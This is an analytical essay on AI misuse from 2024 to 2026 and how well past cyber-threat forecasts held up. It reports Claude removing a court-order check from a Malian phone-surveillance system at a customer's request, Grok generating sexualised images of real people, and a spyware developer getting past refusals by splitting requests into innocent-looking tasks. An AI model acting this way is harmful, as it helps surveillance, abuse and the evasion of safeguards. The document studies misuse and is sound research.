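*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined every case that the magazine Wired had collected from elections around the world in 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it. Half the uses were not deceptive. For the deceptive ones, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content would also have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that it was more useful to study why people want misinformation than how others produce it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, arguing that people often share political material to signal which side they are on.

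Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier predicted that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", so they were evaluating their own forecast, as Bellovin did in 2004. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) analysed a separate database of political deepfakes and also found that deceptive ones were only a fraction of the total, even around elections.

The best-known American case shows that the cost of production mattered little. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. PolitiFact reports that a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. Thousands of people could have afforded to copy the idea, but no similar call became a major event that year. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the two big false stories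 of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to two hurricanes.

AI had made it much easier for political deceivers to make fakes, but it apparently added little marginal risk because they could already spread a false story with a mislabelled photograph or just a sentence.

The count of 78 known deepfakes doesn't show that the risk was low, because some of the best fakes may never have been recognised. Readers raised this objection on Kapoor and Narayanan's website, and one reader replied that it invites people to ignore the evidence and assume that undetectable fakes are everywhere. The possibility of hidden fakes is a good reason to distrust the count, but it isn't evidence of a large effect. Anyone who bases an argument on it should be able to say what evidence would show that the effect was small.

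A single year also provides little evidence about rare events. About 60 countries held national elections in 2024. If deepfakes decided one national election in a hundred on average, there would still be about a 55% chance that they decided none of those 60 (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). The 2024 results are therefore strong evidence against the prediction that AI would disrupt elections everywhere, but very little evidence against the prediction that it will occasionally swing a close one.

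Counting fakes may also miss some of the harm. The political scientist Daniel Schiff, one of Wack's co-authors, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties and reinforcing misleading views of candidates. Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that convincing fakes would make it easier for people to deny real evidence against them. By early 2024, Marchal and colleagues were seeing prominent people dismiss embarrassing recordings as AI-generated. An Indian politician did so with audio clips, which journalists then had tested. The prediction was one of the most accurate in the 2018 report, and it could come true even if no fake fooled anyone or disrupted an election.

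## AI misuse in 2025 and 2026

Marchal and colleagues counted 249 uses of generative AI up to March 2024, of which only three were cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its Claude models to extort 17 organisations within a month. By mid-2026 thieves, spies and political activists were all using AI to do much of the work of breaking into computers.

Most of the evidence of AI misuse comes from the companies that sell the models, which look for customers misusing them, close their accounts and publish some of the cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are good evidence of what some attackers can do but not of how many are doing it. Only one case, of illicit copying, involved Anthropic's strongest models,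 Fable and Mythos, so the cases mostly show what attackers did with weaker models.

### Extortion and theft

The criminal in the August 2025 case used Claude Code, a tool that writes and runs programs. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, religious groups and government bodies, and the ransom demands exceeded $500,000, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ rises as a top AI threat, Anthropic exposes Claude abuse cases* (2025). Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that the criminal automated essentially every part of the attacks. Claude selected the data to steal, analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

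In 2018, Brundage and colleagues imagined software that would choose victims by their wealth. In this case, software did something similar, using victims' wealth to set the demands after the break-in. The demands are a poor guide to what the criminal earned, though, because victims may not pay, and hardly any of WannaCry's did.

In 2026 Anthropic found several thieves working in a similar way. It suspects they belonged to ShinyHunters, a loose group that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to search them for access keys that programmers had left inside. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers, then copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work.

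Attackers used old methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and exploits for unpatched machines. AI mainly replaced skilled labour. People still chose the targets, reviewed what the software had found and turned stolen data into money.

Cheaper labour matters because, as Herley argued in 2010, careful attacks are rarely profitable. Suppose a break-in takes $10,000 worth of work and one victim in 20 pays $100,000. The average break-in earns $5,000 and costs $10,000. If AI cuts the cost of the work to $1,000, the average break-in makes a $4,000 profit. Anthropic thinks this is already making previously unprofitable targets worth attacking. That is plausible, but confirming it would take figures on small victims, and Anthropic's cases mostly involve big ones.

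Criminals have also started stealing access to AI. A stolen key lets an attacker run AI agents at the victim's expense and makes the activity look like the victim's. One Russian-speaking criminal had taken about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. The same person then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in four days, trying but failing to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

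In May 2026 Google described what it believed was the first case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check in a popular administration tool. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have prevented this by alerting the maker.

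Google's evidence was the program's style, which was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. This is good evidence that an AI model wrote the program but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model for help with the code.

Fraud has changed less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to do its existing work more efficiently and without errors. Four months later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

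### Cloned voices

In early 2025, some of Italy's richest business people received phone calls that seemed to come from the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, or his staff. The callers said they needed money to free kidnapped journalists and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. In February, the Guardian reported that police had found and frozen the money in a Dutch bank account.

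The criminals used AI to produce a voice that the victims might recognise, but they still had to supply the story, a list of rich people with their phone numbers, and a bank account to receive the money. They ran into trouble with the bank account, much as the need for money mules had limited bank fraud 15 years earlier.

Large cases like this one and the $25 million video call provide little evidence about the ordinary version of the crime, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble and asks for a few thousand dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that the use of AI in scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is still little systematic data on how common and serious it is.

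### Espionage and weapons

Anthropic's most detailed espionage case involves a Russian-speaking group whose targets and methods fit a state intelligence operation. Public reports link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with a particular interest in military drones, and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. Microsoft had separately described the group's attacks on hotel guests in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for the case.

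Spies have always had to spend time and money replacing their malicious programs once security companies learned to recognise them. This group had AI agents check which of its programs security products recognised, and rewrite those. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", a capable attacker can now rebuild tools faster than defenders can respond. The spies still chose the targets and stepped in when the agents' instructions needed changing.

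A second group, probably in the Chinese city of Changsha, included two undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations and kept AI agents searching for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The worms of 2017 probably required the skills of a state agency, so it is a real change for students to run such a search, even if only a few of the possible flaws turned out to be usable.

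Other customers wanted help with weapons. A cell in northern Yemen used separate copies of Claude to write guidance software, do research and check the code. The cell already had hardware and some expertise. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic blocked many of the requests and eventually banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that works without Claude.

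### Sexual images

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its AI model, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. From this it estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children.

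The larger estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear and doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images of people who don't exist, so the number of victims is unknown. The estimate for children implies only about 100 images in the sample (23,000 ÷ 4.6 million × 20,000), enough to show that there were many thousands of such images but too few for a precise estimate. X restricted the feature in January 2026, after regulators in several countries intervened.

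Apps that undress people in photographs already existed, so Grok added little that was technically new. It made the abuse free and public, and the audience often included the victim. Users only had to choose a photograph and type a short request. Apparently a great many were willing to do this, though very few could have made a convincing fake by hand.

AI-made material showing the abuse of children has also moved from still images to video. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for such material, identified 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Better searching could account for some of the increase, but it could hardly explain a 260-fold rise, which happened mainly because video models had become good enough to produce such material.

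### Politics

In the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, along with the companies that supplied their software. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. One theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist combined the stolen files with tens of millions of rows of older leaked data and published a search engine that let anyone search by name for people connected to a political movement.

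The activist chose the victims and directed the work, while AI agents looked for weaknesses, reviewed code and helped build the search engine. The campaign ran for a month on stolen AI keys. Anthropic thinks it would have needed a team a year earlier. The activist and the Russian spies used similar methods, but the spies also needed people who could make sense of stolen drone designs, so Anthropic goes too far in concluding that intent is now the main difference between small groups and states. One person could also cause a lot of trouble before AI agents existed, as the student who wrote ILOVEYOU showed.

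AI has been less useful for changing people's minds. Anthropic described nine covert attempts to influence public opinion. It traced one to a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenters, apparently in support of whichever side was paying. Anthropic counted 8,913 articles on the sites, written in some 20 languages, and there may have been more, but hardly any real people read most of the ones it found.

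The operations that did reach people used broadcasters that already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude in place of some writers to produce pro-Russian items for a radio station that the Wagner mercenary group had founded in 2017.

Anthropic interrupted several operations before they could build a following, which partly explains their small audiences. But Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly found that none of its own users' attempts had produced a breakthrough in influence operations.

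AI can be highly persuasive, so a lack of persuasiveness does not explain the poor results. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Participants in such experiments have agreed to take part, whereas people running a fake news site must first attract readers.

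In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested whether a chatbot people already use could covertly change their views. In an experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

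This is good evidence that chatbots can't secretly transform their users' politics in a couple of months, but weaker evidence that covert persuasion is harmless. A popular chatbot that moved votes by one point could decide a close election, though opinions about one policy don't translate directly into votes. An influence campaign could also use the open method if it found people willing to talk.

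Surveillance may affect far more people than propaganda does. Anthropic found one customer, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, building a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved. At the customer's request, Claude removed the court-order check from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. The intelligence service supplied the legal power, the network access and the motive, and Claude did most of the engineering. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped further development, but the system still runs on Mali's own computers with a different AI model.

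### Hacking for fun

People who break into computers for the challenge, whom Metcalfe complained about in 1973, barely feature in the companies' reports, but they still exist. In December 2025, Japanese police arrested a 17-year-old over an attack that January on a chain of internet cafés. The attack exposed data on roughly seven million members. The teenager had used ChatGPT to help with the program that extracted the data, and reportedly told police that finding weaknesses was fun.

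The case resembles that of the two Los Angeles students who got into an ARPANET computer, except for the number of people affected. AI probably saved the teenager time, but it's hard to say whether the attack would have failed without it, because teenagers were carrying out serious attacks long before chatbots, including the floods of traffic that hit Yahoo and eBay in 2000.

### The laboratory trial

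Many people have worried that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues tested part of this concern in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They had 153 novices work in a real laboratory and gave a randomly chosen group help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

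A trial like this is much better evidence about uplift than a written test, because laboratory work depends on practical skills that a beginner may get wrong even when a model describes them well. But 153 people is a small sample for measuring success at a difficult task. If half of them had AI, and AI doubled the completion rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. The result therefore makes a huge uplift unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

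The trial also used models from mid-2025, and models from December 2026 are considerably better. Its participants were novices, so it gives little information about how much AI helps a trained biologist. Like every capability test, it couldn't measure how many people would want to use a biological weapon.

### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. According to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026), researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 the company Calif turned bugs in PHP into working exploits with help from AI.

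Calif told the foundation privately, and the biggest web hosts received the fixes before the public did. Many security specialists still expected a wave of break-ins. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Details leaked online and attempts surged (Booth, 2026, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*). *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and Japanese banks had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempts.

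The number of attempts was a very bad measure of the damage. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), from the security company GreyNoise, lists 209,276 exploitation attempts against the company's monitoring computers by 28 October, and two successes. Both came from the same address, and the intruder only made the computer contact that address and then wait five seconds, which looks like a test.

Some early reports of harm also proved unreliable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes how one security company linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim two days later. By 26 October, the flaws had still not been widely exploited.

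Three days later, Dream, another security company, reported a more serious campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese group partly because of the language and AI models the attackers used. The attackers combined the PHP flaws with a separate flaw in Linux to take over firewalls, the devices that protect the edge of a company's network. They were selective, according to figures in Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026).

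| Stage of the campaign | Firewalls |
|---|---|
| Found on the internet | About 19,000 |
| Left after a first selection | About 5,000 |
| On the final target list, in four countries | 240 |
| Broken into | 24 |
| Attacked further | 2 |

The two firewalls the attackers pursued appeared to belong to a network affiliated with the US government. On the other 22, they only left themselves a way back in. Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry in 2017, thought the campaign matched a Chinese group known for attacking such devices. A forecast of a few careful break-ins by spies, rather than thousands of websites wrecked by hackers, would have been about right.

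Whittaker, who admits expecting mass break-ins, thinks they did not happen because the flaws stayed largely secret until the big hosts had fixes, and because the flaws were hard to exploit. An attacker had to adapt the exploit to each kind of system, which is manageable for a spy with 240 targets but very inconvenient for a criminal who wants a million.

That second obstacle may not last. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said the firm had built an exploit that worked on standard configurations under realistic conditions, and the firm kept it private. In November, researchers disclosed a related flaw that reopened the same attack path, as Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

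On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. The alarm was much better founded than the 1992 alarm over the Michelangelo virus, because the PHP flaws affected a large share of the world's websites and working exploits existed. The patches probably prevented some attacks, but nobody can say how many, because the exploit was difficult enough that many attackers would have failed anyway.

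### Whom the reports miss

An AI company can see only its own customers' activity. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on a private computer does not appear in any company's report. OpenAI has also found some attackers using different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each company may see only a part that looks harmless.

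The companies are also more likely to catch careless people. One Iranian customer of Anthropic was developing spyware to use against other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten of the customer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the customer split the job into small, innocent-looking tasks. Someone who made only innocent-looking requests from the start would have been much harder to notice.

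The closest thing to a census is Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it banned for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, but it also covers only misuse that was detected. Anthropic found that the ability to organise AI agents now distinguished dangerous users from the rest better than technical skill did. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That share can't be assumed to hold for all hackers who use AI, because a request for malicious software is one of the easier kinds of misuse to detect.

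The companies cannot see an operation once it leaves their systems, so they often know what a criminal asked for but not whether the victim paid. They also have a commercial interest in these stories, because a report of a sophisticated attack makes the model look powerful and the ban at the end makes the company look responsible. This interest is no reason to think the cases are false, and Microsoft's separate account of the Russian hotel attacks is a reason to take them seriously. But police and charities mostly have to count the victims of cheap frauds and fake nudes, who probably outnumber all the organisations in these reports, and many of these victims never tell anyone.

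## Forecasting errors that recur, and how far the comparison with AI holds

The alarm over the PHP flaws in October 2026 was mistaken in much the same way as the alarm over SATAN in 1995. Both times, many people expected a wave of break-ins, but the new method was harder to use than it looked and defenders had time to prepare.

The table marks 18 forecasts on six points, based on what was publicly known in early December 2026. "Unstated" means that the forecaster said nothing definite enough to check. The harm column covers the kind of harm and its size, if the forecaster gave one. The table omits University College London's ranking of future crimes because its 15-year forecast period runs until 2034.

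| Forecast | Attacker | Motive | Enabler | Date | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ware, 1967: spies and rivals will steal data | Right | Right | Unstated | Unstated | Right | Right |
| Anderson, 1972: one malicious user could compromise a network | Right | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Right | Right |
| Metcalfe, 1973: outsiders can dial in and break in for fun | Right | Right | Right | Unstated | Unstated | Right |
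| Postel, 1975: unwanted messages will tie up computers | Wrong | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Right | Right |
| Bellovin, 1989: attackers could abuse the internet's protocols | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Wrong | Right |
| Officials and others, from 1991: an electronic Pearl Harbor | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Wrong |
| McAfee and others, 1992: Michelangelo will hit millions of PCs | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Right | Unstated | Wrong |
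| SATAN's critics, 1995: unskilled intruders will break in en masse | Wrong | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Wrong |
| Young and Yung, 1996: criminals could encrypt files for ransom | Unstated | Right | Right | Unstated | Right | Right |
| CERT workshop, 1999: hijacked computers will flood websites | Right | Unstated | Unstated | Right | Right | Right |
| Staniford and colleagues, 2001–02: very fast worms | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Right | Unstated | Wrong |
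| Gates, 2004: spam will be solved by 2006 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Pew's experts, 2004 and 2014: a devastating attack within about ten years | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Wrong | Unstated | Wrong |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: fraud by imitating people | Right | Right | Unstated | Right | Unstated | Right |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: attacks with drones and robots | Wrong | Wrong | Unstated | Wrong | Unstated | Wrong |
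| OpenAI, 2019: misuse of GPT-2 | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Wrong | Unstated | Right |
| Journalists and others, 2024: AI fakes will disrupt elections | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Wrong | Unstated | Wrong |
| Security specialists, 2026: mass break-ins through PHP | Wrong | Unstated | Unstated | Wrong | Unstated | Wrong |

Of the 108 marks, 54 are "unstated", and some of the others are debatable. Gates is marked "right" on harm because spam did stop bothering many users, but "wrong" on the date because that took about two years longer than he promised. OpenAI gave no date for the misuse of GPT-2, but its date is marked "wrong" because holding back a model makes sense only if the danger is near. The table has no column for the attacker's technique, which the engineers usually got right.

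All eight forecasts marked wrong on harm overstated it. This is only weak evidence that forecasters generally exaggerate, because 17 of the 18 forecasts are warnings, and people who expected no trouble rarely wrote forecasts that can be marked. Such people could be just as wrong, as were the listeners who told Young and Yung that no victim would ever pay a ransom.

### The recurring errors

Ten of the 18 forecasts specified an attacker, and five of those got the attacker wrong. Postel mostly had broken machines in mind, and Gates pictured spammers who paid for their own computers.

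Historical comparisons can also make people look for the wrong attack. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study in the journal First Monday, traced the phrase in American debate from 1991 to 2016. The phrase nearly always meant catastrophic physical damage, but the officials who used it were often vague about who would attack. After Russia used hacking to interfere in the 2016 presidential election, many people concluded that the phrase had left the country watching for the wrong thing. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?*, suggest that a real attack is more likely to begin with an innocent-looking email.

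The best exception is an appendix to the 1991 report *Computers at Risk*, which Healey quotes. It warned of "patient and motivated" attackers with plenty of money and staff, who would exploit a successful break-in for as long as they could. This describes the state hackers of the 2010s and 2020s well. But such attackers were rare in 1991, and amateurs caused most of the trouble for another decade. A company that prepared only for spies would have done so far too early.

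People also tend to assume that anyone who can attack will. Far more people have had access to drones, leaked exploits and voice cloning than have ever used them to do serious damage. For crimes committed for money, a good reason is that most attacks aren't profitable on average, as *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* argues.

The strongest counter-example is the use of Grok to undress people in photographs, where the assumption would have been a fairly good guide. The tool was free, took seconds and seemed to carry no risk, and the picture was itself the reward. In *Future Imperfect*, an article from the winter of 2001–02, the British Home Office researcher Ekblom had suggested testing any new product or policy for these conditions. The test was whether it would make offenders believe that the risk and effort were low and the reward high, and whether it would reduce their shame and guilt.

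Fifteen of the 18 forecasts left out enablers. Young and Yung's paper is the best exception, since they saw that an extortionist would want electronic money. Research on ordinary theft suggests that leaving out enablers is a serious mistake. In *Hot Products*, Clarke (1999) found that thieves favour things that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. He thinks that how much of a product is stolen may depend critically on the last of these, how easily thieves can dispose of it. Burglars often took televisions and video recorders but rarely food processors, which are also light electronic goods. Stolen bank passwords were more like food processors in that criminals found them hard to turn into money, even though they had plenty of them.

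Forecasters who described a technique correctly often did not know when anyone would use it. Ransomware took 17 years to become a successful business after Young and Yung described it, and some of the attacks Bellovin described took up to 15 years to come into use. Of the four forecasts that got the date right, one relied on a date written into the Michelangelo virus, and another came from experts looking only a few months ahead. Staniford's warning of very fast worms is a more impressive exception because nobody had yet built one, though he was lucky that Slammer reached such speed by a different method from the one he had described.

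Eleven of the forecasts contained no checkable claim about how defenders would respond. Moore and colleagues likewise expected fast worms to become a standard tool in 2003, just as Microsoft was making them much harder to write. Ware did best on defenders' behavior, correctly predicting that the owners of civilian data would spend little on protection. Gates made the opposite mistake by assuming that spammers would not adapt. Ekblom describes crime and prevention as an arms race in which knowledge of what works loses its value over time. For instance, car thieves learned to muffle alarms with quick-setting foam.

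Many forecasters favored dramatic harms over common ones. In 2018, 26 experts listed robot swarms but not fake nudes. Mercatus Center's *Beyond Cyber-Doom* traces such dramatic scenarios to an old Western fear of technology getting out of control. The delegates at University College London did better, ranking impersonation first and burglar robots near the bottom. It is still reasonable to worry about rare disasters, since the NotPetya attack alone did about $10 billion of damage, but forecasts should also include the common harms.

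Vague wording hides all the other errors. The best counterexample is Tippett's 1991 forecast of monthly virus attacks, which was wrong but specific enough that IBM's data could show roughly how far off it was. Warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" are too vague to be measured this way.

### Correct warnings that people ignored

An attack can follow a warning because people misjudged the danger, or because they judged it correctly and did nothing. Microsoft announced the flaw that the Slammer worm exploited and released a patch six months before the attack, so administrators hardly needed better forecasting. By contrast, people misjudged the PHP bugs of 2024, which nobody fixed because they seemed impossible to exploit.

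We can tell the two apart by asking what a perfect forecast would have changed. If Metcalfe had given the exact date of the Morris worm, administrators would probably have prepared for that day. But most would have had little reason to spend money in 1973 on an attack due in 1988. A perfect forecast of the floods of traffic that hit Yahoo and eBay would have changed even less, since the owners of the hijacked computers stood to lose so little from the attacks.

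In 1967, two years before the ARPANET connected its first machines, Ware, who worked at RAND, wrote about foreign agents attacking military computers. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), also a RAND study, therefore goes too far in describing the internet's risks to human safety and national security as "largely unforeseen at its origins". Vermeer does say that the internet's developers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start, and he may mainly have had physical harm in mind.

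Vermeer uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's risks are hard to see while it is still easy to change, and it has become hard to change by the time they are obvious. The internet's early history also suggests that several people saw the risks while change was still fairly easy, but those who could have made the changes had other priorities. If those priorities were the main obstacle, making someone responsible for security would have helped more than another forecast.

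Acting on a warning can also be a mistake. Many PC owners spent time and money on the Michelangelo virus, although the Stoned virus was about three times as common. Ekblom points out that surprises and false alarms can both do harm, so raising the alarm every time is also risky.

### Crime harvests

Ken Pease, a British criminologist, argued that new products usually lead to a wave of crime because their designers don't think about thieves. Grundy, Rogerson and Pease, in *Criminology and the crystal ball* (1998), set out three phases:

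1. Someone introduces an innovation without considering how criminals will use it.
2. Criminals take advantage, which Pease called the crime harvest.
3. The makers add a fix to a product that is already in use.

The plastic window is one of their examples of a pattern they claim to see in every innovation, "from coinage to mobile phones". Early designs held the glass in place with strips on the outside. Burglars exploited this, and manufacturers redesigned the windows.

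The worms fit this three-phase pattern well, since Microsoft overhauled its defences only after years of outbreaks. Grok went through all three phases in a few weeks.

Other cases fit Pease's pattern badly. The ARPANET's designers had heard warnings, so they didn't simply neglect the problem. The crime wave from strong encryption took 17 years to arrive. No visible crime wave followed SATAN, and there was no strong evidence of one after GPT-2. Pease's examples are innovations that people remember because criminals abused them, so they can't show how often innovation leads to a crime wave.

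Clarke's research gives a more useful version of the idea. He cites a 1979 study by Cohen and Felson, which found that light electronic goods helped cause the steep rise in burglary in the 1970s. But thieves were very selective. American theft insurance claims for new cars in 1993–95 were 20 times higher for the worst models than for the best. Forecasters should therefore expect a few innovations to lead to a lot of crime and most to lead to little or none. The best early clue to which innovations will lead to a lot of crime is probably how easily criminals can profit from them.

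Grundy and her co-authors also made their own forecasts, expecting crime harvests from the introduction of the euro, the Year 2000 computer bug and digital television, whose distinctive aerials would show burglars where to go. None of these is remembered for a great crime wave. The euro forecast would be hard to judge anyway, because they expected a harvest "unless very carefully managed" and could credit careful management if none followed. They were open about this, writing that the best outcome for a prediction is to be wrong because people heeded it.

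### Threat inflation

A second group of researchers has the opposite worry, that people hear too many warnings. *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) takes the term "threat inflation" from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who use it for elites' attempts to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. The paper compares American warnings about cyberattacks with the case for invading Iraq in 2003, when officials made claims the public couldn't check and newspapers repeated them. Vice President Cheney then cited a New York Times story as evidence, although its information had come from anonymous officials in the same administration.

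Brito and Watkins's best criticism concerns a 2008 cybersecurity commission's report that outsiders probed US Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. They compare a probe to trying a doorknob. Even an unskilled hacker can do it, and it doesn't show that anyone got in. The attempts against PHP later showed how misleading such counts can be.

They also point out that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered nuclear weapons and also chemical and biological ones, which are far less destructive. Officials could therefore make an unlikely disaster seem more likely by grouping it with a smaller, more probable one. The term "AI misuse" can have the same effect, since it covers both fake nudes, which are common, and biological weapons, which nobody is known to have made with AI.

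Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* replies that someone whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day lives in a bad neighbourhood. It accepts that defence contractors were motivated by money, but points out that researchers had described the problems long before the contractors arrived. It also makes Bellovin's old argument that whatever can happen by accident can happen on purpose. That is a good reason to think an attack is possible, but it doesn't help estimate how likely one is.

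Threat inflation explains some of the errors in the table. Antivirus companies gained from the panic over Michelangelo. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* found that government officials were mainly responsible for spreading fear of such an attack, and that news media repeated their claims uncritically. But SATAN's critics and Pew's respondents had no obvious common interest in exaggerating, and even in the Michelangelo case, knowing who had a financial interest was a poor way to tell who was wrong.

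Brito and Watkins list so many groups with a motive to exaggerate, including journalists, academics, soldiers and members of Congress, that motive is little help in identifying bad forecasts. A more useful test is whether the forecaster counted harm or only something that comes before it, such as infected computers, probes or fake videos. Most of the large overestimates began with counts or guesses of these precursors.

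### How similar AI misuse is to early internet abuse

The comparison could mean that AI misuse will follow the same course as internet abuse, or that people forecasting AI misuse will make the same mistakes. The second claim requires much less similarity between the technologies and already has some support. The last five forecasts in the table involve AI. All five left out enablers and contained no checkable claims about defences, and three overstated the harm.

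Healey supports the first claim, at least for computer security. The early worms spread easily because nearly all computers had the same flaws. After Microsoft improved its software, attackers had to rely more on deception, such as tricking employees and hiding inside networks. Healey expects AI to bring back those early conditions by finding tens of thousands of new flaws. Five years ago, attackers typically took ten months to exploit a flaw after its disclosure. They now take three hours, but organisations still need 243 days on average to install the fix. He thinks security will improve once people have repaired or replaced the old software, but that this could take years.

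The PHP flaws, which became public three months after Healey's article, support only part of the argument. Attackers moved fast, but no outbreak comparable to Slammer followed. The biggest web hosts didn't take 243 days to patch, and attackers had to adapt the exploit to each kind of system, whereas the worms had spread among nearly identical computers everywhere. One case can't settle whether the argument holds, especially as the next flaw may be easier to exploit.

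Vermeer compares AI with the internet, nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds that none is a perfect match. He considers the internet a good model for governing AI only if AI poses minimal risks. But he is asking how governments should control a technology, so his conclusions don't show whether the internet's history is useful to forecasters.

**Professional criminals already exist.** Internet crime took decades to become an industry, partly because thieves had no good way to sell what they stole or collect a ransom. When AI arrived, criminals already had brokers, money mules and bitcoin, so there is no reason to expect 15 years of AI vandalism before the first AI fraud. Criminals were using a cloned voice to steal money by 2019.

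This is a strong objection to copying the internet's timetable, but a weaker one to asking about enablers, because which enablers are missing differs from crime to crime. A gang that extorts companies already has everything it needs to get paid. The people who imitated Italy's defence minister had a convincing voice but no safe bank account, and propagandists with fake news sites still lack readers. Professionals also already have working methods, so a new tool may help them less than it would help a beginner.

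**AI improvements can reach users faster than the early internet did.** The early internet grew quickly. The ARPANET had a little over 200 computers in 1981, and the internet had perhaps 60,000 in late 1988, so the number doubled about every ten months. But each new site had to buy equipment and connect it. A better AI model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, through a network that already exists.

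Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the kind of exploit that made WannaCry possible. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029. Anthropic's Claude Mythos then proved so much better at writing exploits that Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. Most of the wrong dates in the table were too early, but correcting for that by adding a few years to every forecast would have made this one worse.

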